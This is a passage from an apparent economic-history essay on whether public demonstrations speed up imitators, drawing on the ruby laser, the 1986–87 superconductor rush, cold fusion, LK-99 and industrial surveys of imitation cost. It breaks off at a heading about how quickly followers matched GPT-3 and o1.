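The main difficulty with arguing from history is that cases become famous partly because rivals responded. People rarely mention the *Trieste*, for example, when they argue that a demonstration brings imitators. Suppose rivals followed within five years after 20 of 100 striking demonstrations. If writers remember 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the remembered cases will have a quick follower, although the true share is one-fifth. The real numbers are unknown because nobody has a list of all the demonstrations.

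The telescope may have been demonstrated before Lipperhey, with whom its story usually starts. In 1906 the Dutch scholar Cornelis de Waard argued that somebody in Italy had invented it in about 1590, and that it remained an obscure optical toy until Lipperhey's patent application. Van Helden does not think the evidence requires this conclusion. If de Waard was right, the first telescope had no notable imitators for about eighteen years.

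Selection also affects which individuals historians study. They write about Galileo because he built a better telescope, and much less about readers of the same newsletter who did nothing. The four cases include one chosen for its lack of imitators, so they cannot show how often imitation happens. They do show that different channels mattered in different cases.

| Demonstration | Feasibility information | Method information | Access | Mobilization |
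|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Made Italians curious, but they distrusted it | Probably decisive for Galileo | Sarpi tested an instrument, and Galileo may have seen it | Small, since a copy cost little |
| Wright flights in France, 1908 | Proved the Wrights' claims, since flight itself was no longer in doubt | Showed how to turn by banking | Over 100 flights in public view | An industry began soon afterwards |
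| Sputnik, 1957 | Little about satellites, more about Soviet rockets | Almost none | Radio signals and the orbit | Very large in the United States |
| Moon landing, 1969 | Complete | Extensive published reports | Rock samples, but no working hardware | None that lasted |

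## Replication rushes in science, from the laser to LK-99

Galileo and Blériot copied machines that worked. But when a laboratory announces a surprising result, other scientists cannot be sure it is real, and often the quickest way to find out is to try it. If the materials are cheap, many groups will do so at once. The ruby laser, high-temperature superconductors, cold fusion and LK-99 all set off such rushes, but only the first two results held up.

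| Claim | Announcement | What rivals learned at once | First results from another group | Groups involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby laser | Press conference, 7 July 1960 | Pink ruby, a flashlamp, a photograph of a different laser | A working laser within three weeks | Two within four weeks |
| Superconductor near 30 K | Journal paper, September 1986 | The recipe, with a cautious claim | Confirmation by early December | Four by the end of 1986 |
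| Superconductor above 90 K | Press release, 16 February 1987 | The temperature but not the compound | Five to nine days | At least seven by mid-March |
| Cold fusion | Press conference, 23 March 1989 | Palladium, heavy water and few details | Positive reports within three weeks, none of which held up | Dozens at least |
| LK-99 | Preprints, late July 2023 | A recipe that left out details | A failed attempt by the end of July | At least eight by November |

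### The ruby laser

A laser needs a material in which more atoms are in a high-energy state than in the lower state they fall to. Light passing through it makes the atoms release more light of the same kind, and mirrors at each end send the light back and forth until it builds up. In December 1958 Charles Townes of Columbia University and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs published calculations showing that a laser could run on a practical amount of power.

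Many laboratories then set out to build a laser. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) describes programmes at Columbia, Bell Labs, IBM, Westinghouse, American Optical and United Aircraft, among others. A small defence contractor called TRG asked the Pentagon's new research agency for $300,000 and received $999,000. These groups accepted that a laser was possible but disagreed about what to make it from.

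In September 1959 Schawlow told a conference that pink ruby would not work as a laser. Its atoms fall back to their lowest state, which is normally full, so a laser would have to empty much of that state first. Another researcher had also measured ruby's efficiency at turning absorbed light into red light as about 1%. Theodore Maiman, a physicist at Hughes Research Laboratories, distrusted that figure and measured it again. He got about 75%, according to Rigby (2010), in *And then there was light*. He also gave up on the continuous beam that most of his rivals wanted, and lit the ruby with the brief, very bright flash of a photographer's flashlamp. The laser worked on 16 May 1960.

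*Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's paper on the laser, apparently taking it for another minor report on microwave devices. Hughes, his employer, then heard from a conference in Rochester that Columbia was close to success. This led the company to call a press conference, where it announced the laser to all its rivals a month before Maiman's short paper appeared in *Nature*. According to the science writer Hecht in *The Discovery of the Laser*, Columbia was not close at all, and a visiting scientist there had been too enthusiastic.

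The manager in charge of laser research at Bell Labs read the story in the *New York Times* on 8 July and called a meeting. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010), in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, recall that Ali Javan, who was working on a gas laser, firmly disbelieved the claim. Schawlow, who had dismissed pink ruby in public, was willing to believe it. The meeting ended without a decision. At Columbia, Isaac Abella told a reporter that ruby could not have worked. He changed his mind only after he heard about the method, which used a flashlamp.

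Donald Nelson decided to build a laser and that afternoon ordered a flashlamp from a photographic dealer in Manhattan, choosing the model he thought he saw in the newspaper photograph. The photograph showed a later device with a longer ruby rod and a larger lamp, because the photographer had found Maiman's first laser too small. Nelson and Robert Collins got a long rod from a colleague, had a technician polish the ends by hand and silvered them. The first flash shredded the coating on their reflector, so they replaced it with powdered magnesium oxide. On 1 August, 24 days after the newspaper story, their laser produced an intense narrow beam. TRG had done the same a few days earlier, also working from press reports.

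How much Bell took from Maiman is still disputed. Nelson and colleagues say that Maiman's published papers were too vague for them to reproduce his results, and that the misleading photograph was their main clue. Maiman's widow told Rigby that Bell had the photograph, the news that pink ruby worked and a copy of his unpublished paper. Both accounts say that Bell had the photograph. It may have helped the Bell team more than a correct one would have, because Maiman's first ruby was short and of poor quality, and he did not see a narrow beam until he got better crystals on 20 July.

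Both quick followers had been trying to build a laser for well over a year. TRG had its contract, and Bell Labs already had ruby, a spectrograph and several people who knew the theory. Wuerker (2010), in *More light on ruby laser's history*, says that he and others who knew Maiman also reproduced the experiment independently, but gives no dates. Groups that were not already in the race seem to have taken longer. Hecht, in *The Birth of the Laser Industry*, mentions three men who left the University of Michigan in 1961 to sell ruby lasers they had developed there.

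News of the ruby laser also helped rivals working with other materials. At IBM, Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson had planned to cut calcium fluoride crystals into rectangular blocks. Instead, they ordered rods with silvered ends, bought flashlamps, and had two new kinds of laser working by early December 1960.

The work of Javan's group at Bell Labs gives a rough idea of what would have happened without Maiman. The group began work in 1958 on a gas laser that used an electric discharge in helium and neon, so it needed neither ruby nor a flashlamp. The laser first worked on 12 or 13 December 1960. Rigby says the Hughes announcement brought new money and conviction to the whole field, which may have hurried Javan along. But if his group would have finished at about the same time anyway, the world learned that lasers were possible only five months sooner because of the press conference, and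 the larger effect was that people with ruby rods learned which lamp to buy.

### Superconductors from 30 to 93 kelvin

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. In 1986 the highest known critical temperature was 23.2 kelvin (about −250 °C), a record set in 1973. That January, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at up to 35 kelvin in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. When they published in September, they cautiously claimed only "features associated with an onset of granular superconductivity near 30 K", according to Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*.

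Two French chemists had studied the same oxides in 1984, but had heated them in a way that does not produce the superconducting compound. Bednorz and Müller described how to make it, but there was no immediate rush to replicate their result. Researchers had previously seen sudden drops in resistance, most famously in 1973, that turned out to be something other than superconductivity, and many leading researchers were working on a different class of superconductors.

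On 4 December, at a conference in Boston, Paul Chu of the University of Houston ended a talk on another oxide with resistance data that supported the Zurich result. Koichi Kitazawa of the University of Tokyo then told the audience that his group had confirmed it with magnetic measurements. A superconductor pushes out a weak magnetic field, and few other effects can imitate this, so magnetic measurements are much stronger evidence than a fall in resistance. By the end of the month, groups in Tokyo, Beijing and Bell Labs had each replaced the barium with strontium and reached about 40 kelvin, and Chu's group had seen superconductivity begin at 52 kelvin under high pressure. Physics Today wrote that everyone with experience in the field dropped what they were doing. The recipe had been in print for three months by then, but people now believed the result.

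The next step was much larger. On 29 January 1987 Maw-Kuen Wu and his students at the University of Alabama in Huntsville found a compound of yttrium, barium and copper oxide that superconducted at about 93 kelvin. It could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed, so the discovery mattered to industry as well as to physicists. A complaint in The Scientist's *Letters* said the media had wrongly credited Chu, Wu's collaborator and former mentor, with the discovery. APS's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls the small partnership a long shot in a field that IBM and Bell Labs dominated, and says the Huntsville equipment was not well suited to such high temperatures.

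On 16 February the National Science Foundation announced that the Alabama and Houston team had seen superconductivity at up to 92 kelvin. On a patent attorney's advice, the team did not name the compound. It sent out no preprints and told callers to wait for the 2 March issue of *Physical Review Letters*. For a short time, leading laboratories knew that such a material existed and that it was probably an oxide like the ones they were already making, but they did not know which one.

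For most of them, this period ended on 25 February, when the *People's Daily* in Beijing reported that Chinese physicists had found superconductivity at up to 100 kelvin in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper. Bellcore, the telephone companies' research laboratory, had mixed five samples of those ingredients on 3 January, but magnetic tests had suggested that the material was very likely not superconducting. On the day of the Chinese report, Bellcore's researchers measured the samples' resistance, and two of the five superconducted at 91 kelvin. *Physical Review Letters* received their paper two days later.

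Bellcore thus had the right material for nine days after learning that a superconductor at 92 kelvin existed. Its researchers went back to those samples only after they learned which elements the superconductor contained, and they did so within hours. Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo, which had done much to confirm the Zurich result, also succeeded only after hearing about the Chinese compound.

This case comes about as close as any of these rushes to separating feasibility information from method information, and method information mattered more. But nine days is a short test. Physicists everywhere were swapping one element for another in the same family of oxides, and some laboratory would probably have tried yttrium within weeks. Another group, under Kagoshima at the University of Tokyo, announced a superconductor at around 90 kelvin on 21 February, also without naming the material. It is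 unclear whether the American news spurred on that group or the Chinese one, or whether they would have found the material at the same time anyway.

Chu may also have tried to mislead his rivals, though this is disputed. The manuscripts he sent to the journal gave the symbol for ytterbium, Yb, instead of Y, for yttrium. He corrected them shortly before they went to print and blamed a typing error. Some physicists suspected he had done it on purpose, in case referees or the journal's staff leaked the formula, and rumours about ytterbium did circulate before publication. If so, he was trying to protect the method for a few weeks after the material's existence became public. Ytterbium was a risky decoy, because it works too. By mid-March laboratories had replaced yttrium with ytterbium or one of ten other elements and still got superconductivity above 90 kelvin.

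A different rumour came closer to misleading people. Chu's team had sent a sample to Los Alamos for magnetic tests, and word got out that it "looked green". The sample was a mixture, and within days of starting work on the material, several laboratories found that the superconducting part was black.

On 18 March physicists filled the 1,140 seats for a panel on the new materials at the New York Hilton within minutes. Hundreds more people stood in the aisles, and the session ran until 3:15 a.m. Only one of the 3,080 ordinary abstracts that the American Physical Society had received for that week's meeting concerned the original Zurich oxide. At the panel, groups from Bell Labs, Los Alamos, Tokyo and elsewhere described materials that superconduct above 90 kelvin, about a month after the first announcement.

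They were quick because the work was easy for people who had a furnace and some experience. A chemist ground together powders of common oxides and carbonates, baked them at around 900 °C, pressed the result into pellets and baked those. James Smith of Los Alamos said every third-world country could make the materials. Good samples were harder to make because the amount of oxygen, the temperature and the speed of cooling all mattered.

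The rush also produced a false lead. Several groups saw resistance fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand at about 240 kelvin. The signal was reproducible, and many of them thought it resembled the one that had led to the discovery of superconductivity at 90 kelvin. Chu said that superconductivity at 240 kelvin might come soon if the same luck held. It did not come, but physicists had good reason to take the signal seriously, because they had just seen one astonishing result confirmed.

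### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy, normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had used a rod of palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen, to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said the jar gave off much more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could explain, so the deuterium nuclei must be fusing inside the metal.

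Like Maiman's employers, the university had called the press before the paper was out, and other scientists started from news coverage. Physicists at MIT studied television footage of the chemists' laboratory to check a radiation signal that was supposed to show fusion. The apparatus looked simple enough for any chemistry department to assemble. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported extra heat, and one at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, which deuterium fusion should produce. The Georgia Tech group withdrew its claim within days, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat. By then the Utah legislature had voted $5 million for cold fusion research.

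Even without new experiments, physicists had a strong reason to doubt the claim. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, about half of the reactions release a neutron. The energy of each reaction is well known, so one watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Pons and Fleischmann at times claimed several watts, and that much fusion would have given anyone standing beside the jar a lethal dose of radiation. They had reported neutrons at a tiny fraction of the rate their heat implied. Either the fusion was of a kind nobody had seen before, or their heat figures were wrong.

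Nathan Lewis of Caltech told a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May that his group had tried to reproduce cold fusion and found no extra heat, neutrons or other products of fusion. He also suggested that the reported heat could have been a measurement error. If nobody stirred the liquid, some parts of the jar would be warmer than others, and a thermometer in a warm part would make the total heat seem larger than it was. For most physicists this settled the question, 39 days after the press conference. In November a panel for the American Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that cold fusion was real.

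Refuting cold fusion took a long time partly because nobody had a full recipe. Pons and Fleischmann said that a rod might need weeks to absorb enough deuterium, so a laboratory that saw nothing after ten days might have stopped too soon. It might also have bought the wrong palladium. Every failure could be explained away, and some of the explanations were reasonable, because new results are often difficult to reproduce at first. Missing details slow down imitators of a real discovery, and they also make a false one harder to refute.

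### LK-99

In late July 2023 a South Korean team led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon posted preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed, claiming that a grey-black material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Physicists had wanted such a material for decades. LK-99 was a lead phosphate mineral with copper in place of some of the lead. Its resistance fell sharply near 105 °C, and in a video a small piece partly lifted off a magnet.

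The ingredients were common and the recipe was public, so people began making LK-99 straight away. By the end of July, one laboratory had confirmed that the recipe produced the compound, but it saw no levitation and none of the strong magnetic repulsion expected of a superconductor, according to *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023). A group in China then reported that a sample did levitate. Another Chinese group got pieces to half-levitate and traced the effect to ordinary magnetism of the kind found in iron.

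Theorists responded as quickly as experimenters. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions*, which appeared in August 2023, cites at least four calculations of what might make the material special, including one that calls it "the room-temperature superconductor" in its title. Those calculations could make the claim look more plausible without adding any evidence that it was true.

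Experimental results on LK-99 conflicted. A group in Manchester found no sign of superconductivity and reviewed other attempts in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023). The group attributed the disagreements to uneven samples, which it blamed on the lack of a precise recipe. Attempts to replicate cold fusion had also been stuck for weeks with conflicting results.

The LK-99 replication effort moved faster because somebody found out what the original team had probably seen. The ingredients contained copper and sulphur, and the recipe left copper sulphide behind as an impurity. At about 112 °C, copper sulphide's crystal structure changes, and its resistance changes by a factor of a thousand or more. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, measured pure copper sulphide and then LK-99 that contained some. The resistance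 of both fell sharply as they cooled but never reached zero. ScienceAlert's *LK-99 Is No Radical Superconductor After All, Scientists Confirm* notes that the transition temperature is close to the 105 °C that the Korean team had reported. The explanation came in early August, less than three weeks after the first preprint.

Other groups then tested the explanation by studying LK-99 without copper sulphide. In *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023), one group dissolved the copper sulphide and was left with a semiconductor that magnets repel only weakly. In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), another grew pure crystals, which were highly insulating and showed no phase transition up to 800 kelvin. In November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reported that samples made closely to the published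 recipe reproduced the strange electrical and magnetic behaviour, that a sample without copper sulphide did not, and that copper sulphide by itself did.

In one sense, the Korean result was replicable. Careful laboratories followed the instructions and saw the same drop in resistance, but they could not confirm that superconductivity caused it.

### How much one replication is worth

Suppose a laboratory announces a startling result, and a rival gives it a 5% chance of being right, based on similar past announcements. An independent group then tries to repeat it. If the claim is true, the group has a 70% chance of succeeding, because the work is difficult. If it is false, the group still has a 5% chance of mistakenly concluding that it has succeeded.

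Out of 2,000 claims like this one, 100 would be true, and the second group would confirm 70 of them. It would also wrongly confirm 95 of the 1,900 false claims. Of the 165 confirmed claims, 70 would be true, so one successful replication raises the rival's belief from 5% to about 42%. A second success by another independent group would raise it to about 91%. A failed first attempt would have lowered the rival's belief from 5% to 1.6%.

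The firm in the quitting model needed to be at least 40% confident before research was worth its cost. With these numbers, it would ignore the announcement and start work after one replication. A demonstration can therefore be public for months before it affects a rival, as the Zurich paper was in the autumn of 1986.

The calculation depends heavily on how easily a false claim can pass the test. Copper sulphide would produce a fall in resistance in almost any group's LK-99. Suppose a group measuring only resistance has a 50% chance of seeing the effect even if the material is not a superconductor. A positive result then raises the rival's belief in the claim from 5% to just 7%. Two groups that follow the same flawed recipe or use the same type of faulty detector are not really independent.

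Before announcing its superconductor, Chu's team sent the sample to Los Alamos, where a group with no stake in the result measured how it responded to a magnetic field. This ruled out a faulty thermometer in Houston as the explanation, though not a mistake in the team's preparation. The paper also called the effect "stable and reproducible", a phrase Chu said he chose to overcome his colleagues' scepticism. They were already easier to persuade than usual because they had spent two months watching the record temperature rise.

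A researcher's reputation affects how believable a claim seems at first. Physicists expected the first laser to come from Bell Labs, Columbia or TRG, and some doubted Maiman partly because he worked for an aircraft company. Visits can also help people judge a claim. Hecht (2010) writes in *More light on ruby laser's history* that Amnon Yariv of Bell Labs went to see Maiman soon after the press conference and told his manager that Maiman had made the first laser. Yet a *Time* reporter who had attended the press conference was not convinced until October, when he saw the Bell Labs version put a red spot on a screen.

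### Who can join in, and what a false alarm costs

All of these rushes began with something people could try on a laboratory bench. Baking an oxide or wiring up a flashlamp took days, and thousands of scientists already had the training. Far fewer could have joined if each attempt had needed a uranium plant or, as with the AI model GPT-3, a large cluster of computers. Bell Labs copied the ruby laser in 24 days, thanks at least as much to what it already had on the premises as to what it had read in the newspaper.

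Cheap tests also attract people who do not believe the claim. If a laboratory gives a result a 5% chance of being right, and being among the first to confirm it would be worth $2 million, the test is worth running if it costs less than $100,000. Many scientists who made LK-99 probably thought it would not superconduct. A rival that had to spend $50 million to check a claim would wait for somebody else to do it or demand much better evidence.

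For the group as a whole, though, a false existence proof is expensive. If fifty laboratories each spend $50,000 on a mistake, they waste $2.5 million, and their better scientists put other work aside. Less would be wasted if one good group tested the claim and told the rest, but every group wants to be that one. A government could exploit this by bluffing about a secret weapon, and its rivals could not buy a sample to test.

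A rejected claim can keep drawing effort for decades. Between 2015 and 2019, about three decades after most physicists had rejected cold fusion, Google paid about thirty researchers to look at it again with better instruments. They found no evidence of it, but they did not regard the money as wasted, because they had developed useful measuring techniques.

False alarms also hurt honest discoverers. Each false alarm about superconductors before 1986 made the next report less believable, so readers of Bednorz and Müller's paper were more doubtful from the start. Their result was correct and anyone with a furnace could have checked it, but most of their colleagues took months to try.

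## Surveys of what imitation costs and how long it takes

A company copying a rival's product runs little risk of finding that the original never worked, as a laboratory repeating a scientific result might, because customers are already using the product. The company can usually also buy one and take it apart. Surveys of imitation therefore measure a follower's combined savings from knowing that the product works, knowing something about the method, and having access to the product. Knowing only that it works should save less, unless the surveys leave something out.

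### How much cheaper it is to copy

The figures people usually cite come from Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), which covers 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. The researchers chose the companies and products more or less at random. For each product, they compared the innovator's spending with what a rival would spend to copy it legally. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated the figures for the other 14.

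On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. The ratios varied widely, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, which summarises the study. Only about half of the products had a cost ratio between 40% and 90%, and only about half had a time ratio between 40% and 100%. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original had. This was often because the innovator had know-how that patents did not reveal and rivals could not easily get, gained from years of developing and making related products, rather than because the copy was better.

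In those cases a rival could know that the product worked and sold, buy one, and still save nothing, which is a problem for the strong form of the claim. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield cites Du Pont's nylon as an invention that would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally, although anyone could buy a pair of nylon stockings.

The saving is modest partly because Mansfield counted more than research. His costs cover applied research, specifications, a pilot plant or prototype, plant and equipment, and manufacturing and marketing startup. Suppose an innovator spends $10 million on a product, with $4 million going to research and prototypes and $6 million to the plant and marketing. An imitator that spends $0.5 million on research and the full $6 million on the rest has a cost ratio of 65%, even though it skipped seven-eighths of the research. Mansfield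 (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the share of the innovator's spending that went to research explains part of the variation in this ratio between products, presumably because research is the part an imitator can skip.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) covered only research and development costs but surveyed far more people, 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. Each answered as an observer of a whole industry, estimating what it would cost a typical firm to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table counts industries by their median estimate, as a percentage of the innovator's research and development cost.

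| Type of new product | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or impossible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |

The answers for major unpatented products are close to Mansfield's average, but copying a typical product is much cheaper and quicker. In 85 of 129 industries, the median answer was that rivals could duplicate a typical unpatented product within a year. For a major one, the median answer in 89 industries was one to three years. The bomb, the satellite and the aeroplane were all major innovations, so the figures for major products are the relevant ones. Managers in most industries also thought that no more than five firms could duplicate a major new product. In a few industries, including guided missiles, duplication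 was very expensive with or without a patent, probably because the products were so complex.

Patents help show the value of information about methods, because a patent publishes a method while restricting its use. Mansfield asked companies how much their patents had raised imitation costs, and the median answer was 11%. The median was about 30% for drugs, whose composition a rival could often work out quickly, and about 7% for electronics and machinery. Among the 33 products in his breakdown, patents raised the cost of copying by less than 20% for 23 and at least doubled it for six. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

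For two products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovators had kept essential information secret and would have had to publish some of it. Levin and colleagues found a similar effect in between two and fourteen industries, depending on the type of innovation. Managers in these industries reported that patents reduced the cost or time of duplication, and many also complained that patent documents disclosed too much. Since rivals knew the products worked whether or not they were patented, any saving from disclosure came from information about methods.

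### The cost of the projects that failed

Mansfield measured the innovator's cost as the cost of taking one product from applied research to launch. Nothing in his summaries suggests that he added a share of the cost of the company's failed projects, although he did include research that never reached the market when he studied the returns on 17 other innovations. The omission matters here because a follower who knows that something works should save mainly by avoiding failures.

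Suppose a company tries four projects and only one succeeds. The successful project costs $10 million, and a rival can copy the result for $6.5 million, or 65% of that cost, which matches Mansfield's average. The true cost of the success also includes what the company spent on the other three projects before giving up.

| Spent on each failed project | Innovator's total cost | Saved by avoiding the failures | Copying cost as a share of the total |
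|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $10 million | – | 65% |
| $2 million | $16 million | $6 million | 41% |
| $5 million | $25 million | $15 million | 26% |
| $10 million | $40 million | $30 million | 16% |

If each failure cost $2 million, a rival who learned only which of the four goals was achievable would spend $10 million instead of $16 million. Having the product to copy would save another $3.5 million. Knowing which goal was achievable would account for nearly two-thirds of the total saving, but the survey's figures would not include that part. If each failure cost as much as the success, the share would be about nine-tenths.

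This is the best argument that surveys understate the value of an existence proof, but it depends on why the projects failed. If three of the four goals were impossible, the rival saves the full amount. If all four projects were different routes to the same goal, only information about which method worked would save the money. Some projects fail because the product works but nobody wants it. Many of the 17 innovations in Mansfield's study of returns made little money or lost it, even though every one had reached the market. A rival who sees a product selling well avoids that kind of failure too, but can't learn anything about sales from an atomic explosion or a record test score.

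One success in four may also be too pessimistic for ordinary industrial research. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) asked 100 firms to classify their spending, and only about a quarter went to projects they gave less than an even chance of success. With one $2 million failure for each success, the innovator would spend $12 million in total and copying would cost 54% of that, fairly close to the published average. A government trying to build the first atomic bomb probably faced worse odds than a company developing a new detergent.

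The survey does not seem to count imitators' failures either. If one copying attempt in five failed after the rival had spent the whole $6.5 million, each successful copy would cost about $8.1 million on average. Knowing which of its four projects to choose would also have saved a company money without necessarily saving time. A company that ran the projects one after another would have finished much sooner, but one that ran them side by side would have launched on the same day.

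### When the news gets out

Mansfield's 70% is a ratio of working times, not a measure of catch-up time. He measured the imitator's time from the start of its own applied research, which could be years before or after the innovator's launch. The gap between the two products therefore depends on when the rival found out and decided to start.

In 1985 Mansfield published *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, based on data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product was and how it worked within about a year. Many rivals must therefore have heard about a product before its launch. This early news was weaker than an existence proof, since it showed only that a competitor thought the project was worth the money.

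Suppose a company spends a year on applied research, decides to develop a product and launches it four years later. A rival hears about the decision 15 months after it is made and starts work at once. If the rival needs 70% of the innovator's five years, or three and a half years, it will launch nine months after the innovator. A rival that starts only at the launch will be three and a half years behind. Both have an imitation time of three and a half years, but the first rival learned hardly anything from the launch.

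Rivals also learned the details of a new product well before they could copy it. Most knew them within about a year, but managers in Levin and colleagues' survey usually thought duplicating a major product would take one to three years. The remaining time presumably went on the engineering and plant that a rival needs even when it knows roughly what to make.

A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measures the spread of ideas through citations. The most common lag between one company publishing a scientific paper and another company citing it averages 3.3 years. For technology, the same method and the same companies give 4.8 years. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's, but a citation appears only after somebody has used an idea and written up the result, and a rival could have heard about the idea years earlier. The two studies are compatible if companies learn of ideas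 quickly but build on them slowly.

### What companies try to protect

Levin and colleagues asked research managers to rate several ways of protecting an innovation's competitive advantage, from 1 for not at all effective to 7 for very effective. The managers did not believe that launching a product gives away most of the company's advantage, as it would if the main secret were that the product could exist.

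| Way of protecting an innovation | Average for products | Average for processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents to secure royalty income | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Managers rated lead time, the advantage of being first, highly for both products and processes. It would be worth little if competitors followed soon after learning that a product worked. The learning curve, the fall in costs as a company gains experience of making something, helps only once production has begun, when the product is usually no longer secret. Managers rated secrecy lower for products than for manufacturing processes, since a company has to show a product to customers to sell it but can use a process behind factory walls.

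Processes are the more interesting case because a company may be able to hide that one exists. Levin and colleagues note that firms sometimes avoid patenting a process so as not to disclose "either the fact or the details of an innovation". The managers gave very similar estimates for processes and products, though one might expect processes to be much harder to copy if hiding their existence were very valuable. However, the managers were estimating the cost of duplicating a process they already knew a competitor had, so the comparison cannot show how often a process went uncopied because nobody outside the company had heard of it.

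The managers also rated seven ways of learning about a rival's technology. For products, independent research and development rated highest at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the rival's researchers and reading publications scored just over 4. One manager explained that doing independent research to work out what a competitor had done also helped his firm's own programme. News that a rival had succeeded was not among the options.

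Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, repeated part of the earlier survey with data from 1994. They sent questionnaires to 3,240 research laboratories of American manufacturers and analysed 1,165 of the 1,478 replies. They asked for the percentage of recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, instead of ratings on a seven-point scale, which people use differently. Companies in most industries relied least on patents and most on secrecy and lead time.

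Companies in most industries also seemed to rely much more on secrecy to protect new products than they had when Levin and colleagues ran their survey. Cohen and colleagues point out that a firm may keep a product secret until launch and then use patents, marketing or lead time. Some of the secrecy they measured may therefore have hidden that a product was coming, and some may have hidden how the company made it. The survey question covers both, so the answers cannot show which kind managers valued more.

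### Followers who hear the same news

Most companies in an industry eventually hear when a new technology works, so if some follow much faster than others, the news itself cannot explain the difference. Mansfield's 1988 study compared random samples of 50 Japanese and 75 American firms in chemicals, rubber, machinery, metals, electrical equipment and instruments. Both groups agreed that the Japanese firms developed and introduced new products and processes faster and more cheaply.

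The Japanese firms had this advantage only with technology from outside the company. They were no quicker or cheaper than the Americans when an innovation came from their own laboratories. Companies in both countries could presumably find out that an outside technology worked, so the Japanese were probably better at adapting it. Mansfield thinks part of America's problem was that its firms did not use other people's technology as well as the Japanese did. But he did not compare pairs of firms copying the same thing, and the Japanese may have chosen outside technologies that were easier to adapt.

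The study also shows how unreliable managers' estimates can be. The Japanese firms thought Americans took 18% longer on average, while the American firms put the difference at 6%. In electrical equipment the two estimates were 42% and 3%. The firms had reasonably precise figures for their own projects but sometimes relied on their executives' judgment for rivals. The 1981 study's figures for the 14 products without an imitator have a similar weakness, because the innovators were estimating what a competitor would have to spend and might well have exaggerated out of pride.

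Copying may be slow even when a company has nothing to invent. Industrial robots were largely an American invention, and manufacturers could see them working in other factories. Mansfield measured how long it took, after the first company in an industry installed a robot, for half of the major potential users to do the same. The average was 12 years in ten American industries and eight years in four Japanese ones. He found that Japan's later start, which let its firms draw on experience elsewhere, explained the whole difference. Japanese firms also used four to eight times as many robots per employee, partly because they would often accept a 20% return on the investment when American firms wanted 30% or more.

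The companies that took more than a decade to buy a robot almost certainly knew that robots worked. Many were probably waiting for proof that robots would be profitable, or for someone else to learn how to use them. In the terms of the research models, some firms faced a high cost or a low value of success, and they would not have started even if they had been certain that the technology worked. Surveys of finished imitations miss the firms that never try, including any that a rival's success discouraged.

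### Old figures from large manufacturers

Nearly all of these numbers describe American manufacturing between the 1970s and the 1990s. The 1981 study covered large firms in four industries. Levin and colleagues left out companies that were not publicly traded, so they missed most start-ups, which may follow a leader quite differently. When a journal reprinted the survey, Evans (2013) wrote in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)* that over 50 years economists had learned much more about several other subjects but not much more about innovation, despite hundreds of studies.

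The surveys also compare an imitator with the innovator, so they don't show how long the imitator would have taken without the innovator's example. Firms can spend more to finish sooner, so some of the variation in both ratios reflects how much of a hurry the imitator was in. AI developers publish dated releases, so researchers can measure the gaps between leaders and followers without relying on managers' memories.

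## How quickly GPT-3 and o1 were matched

Two races between AI developers are especially well documented. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks after seeing a few written examples, and other companies spent the next two years building models like it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek matched its scores about four months later. OpenAI had explained much of how it built GPT-3 but very little of how it built o1. If followers depended mainly on information about methods, they should have taken longer to match o1 than GPT-3.

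### From GPT-3 to Gopher and OPT-175B

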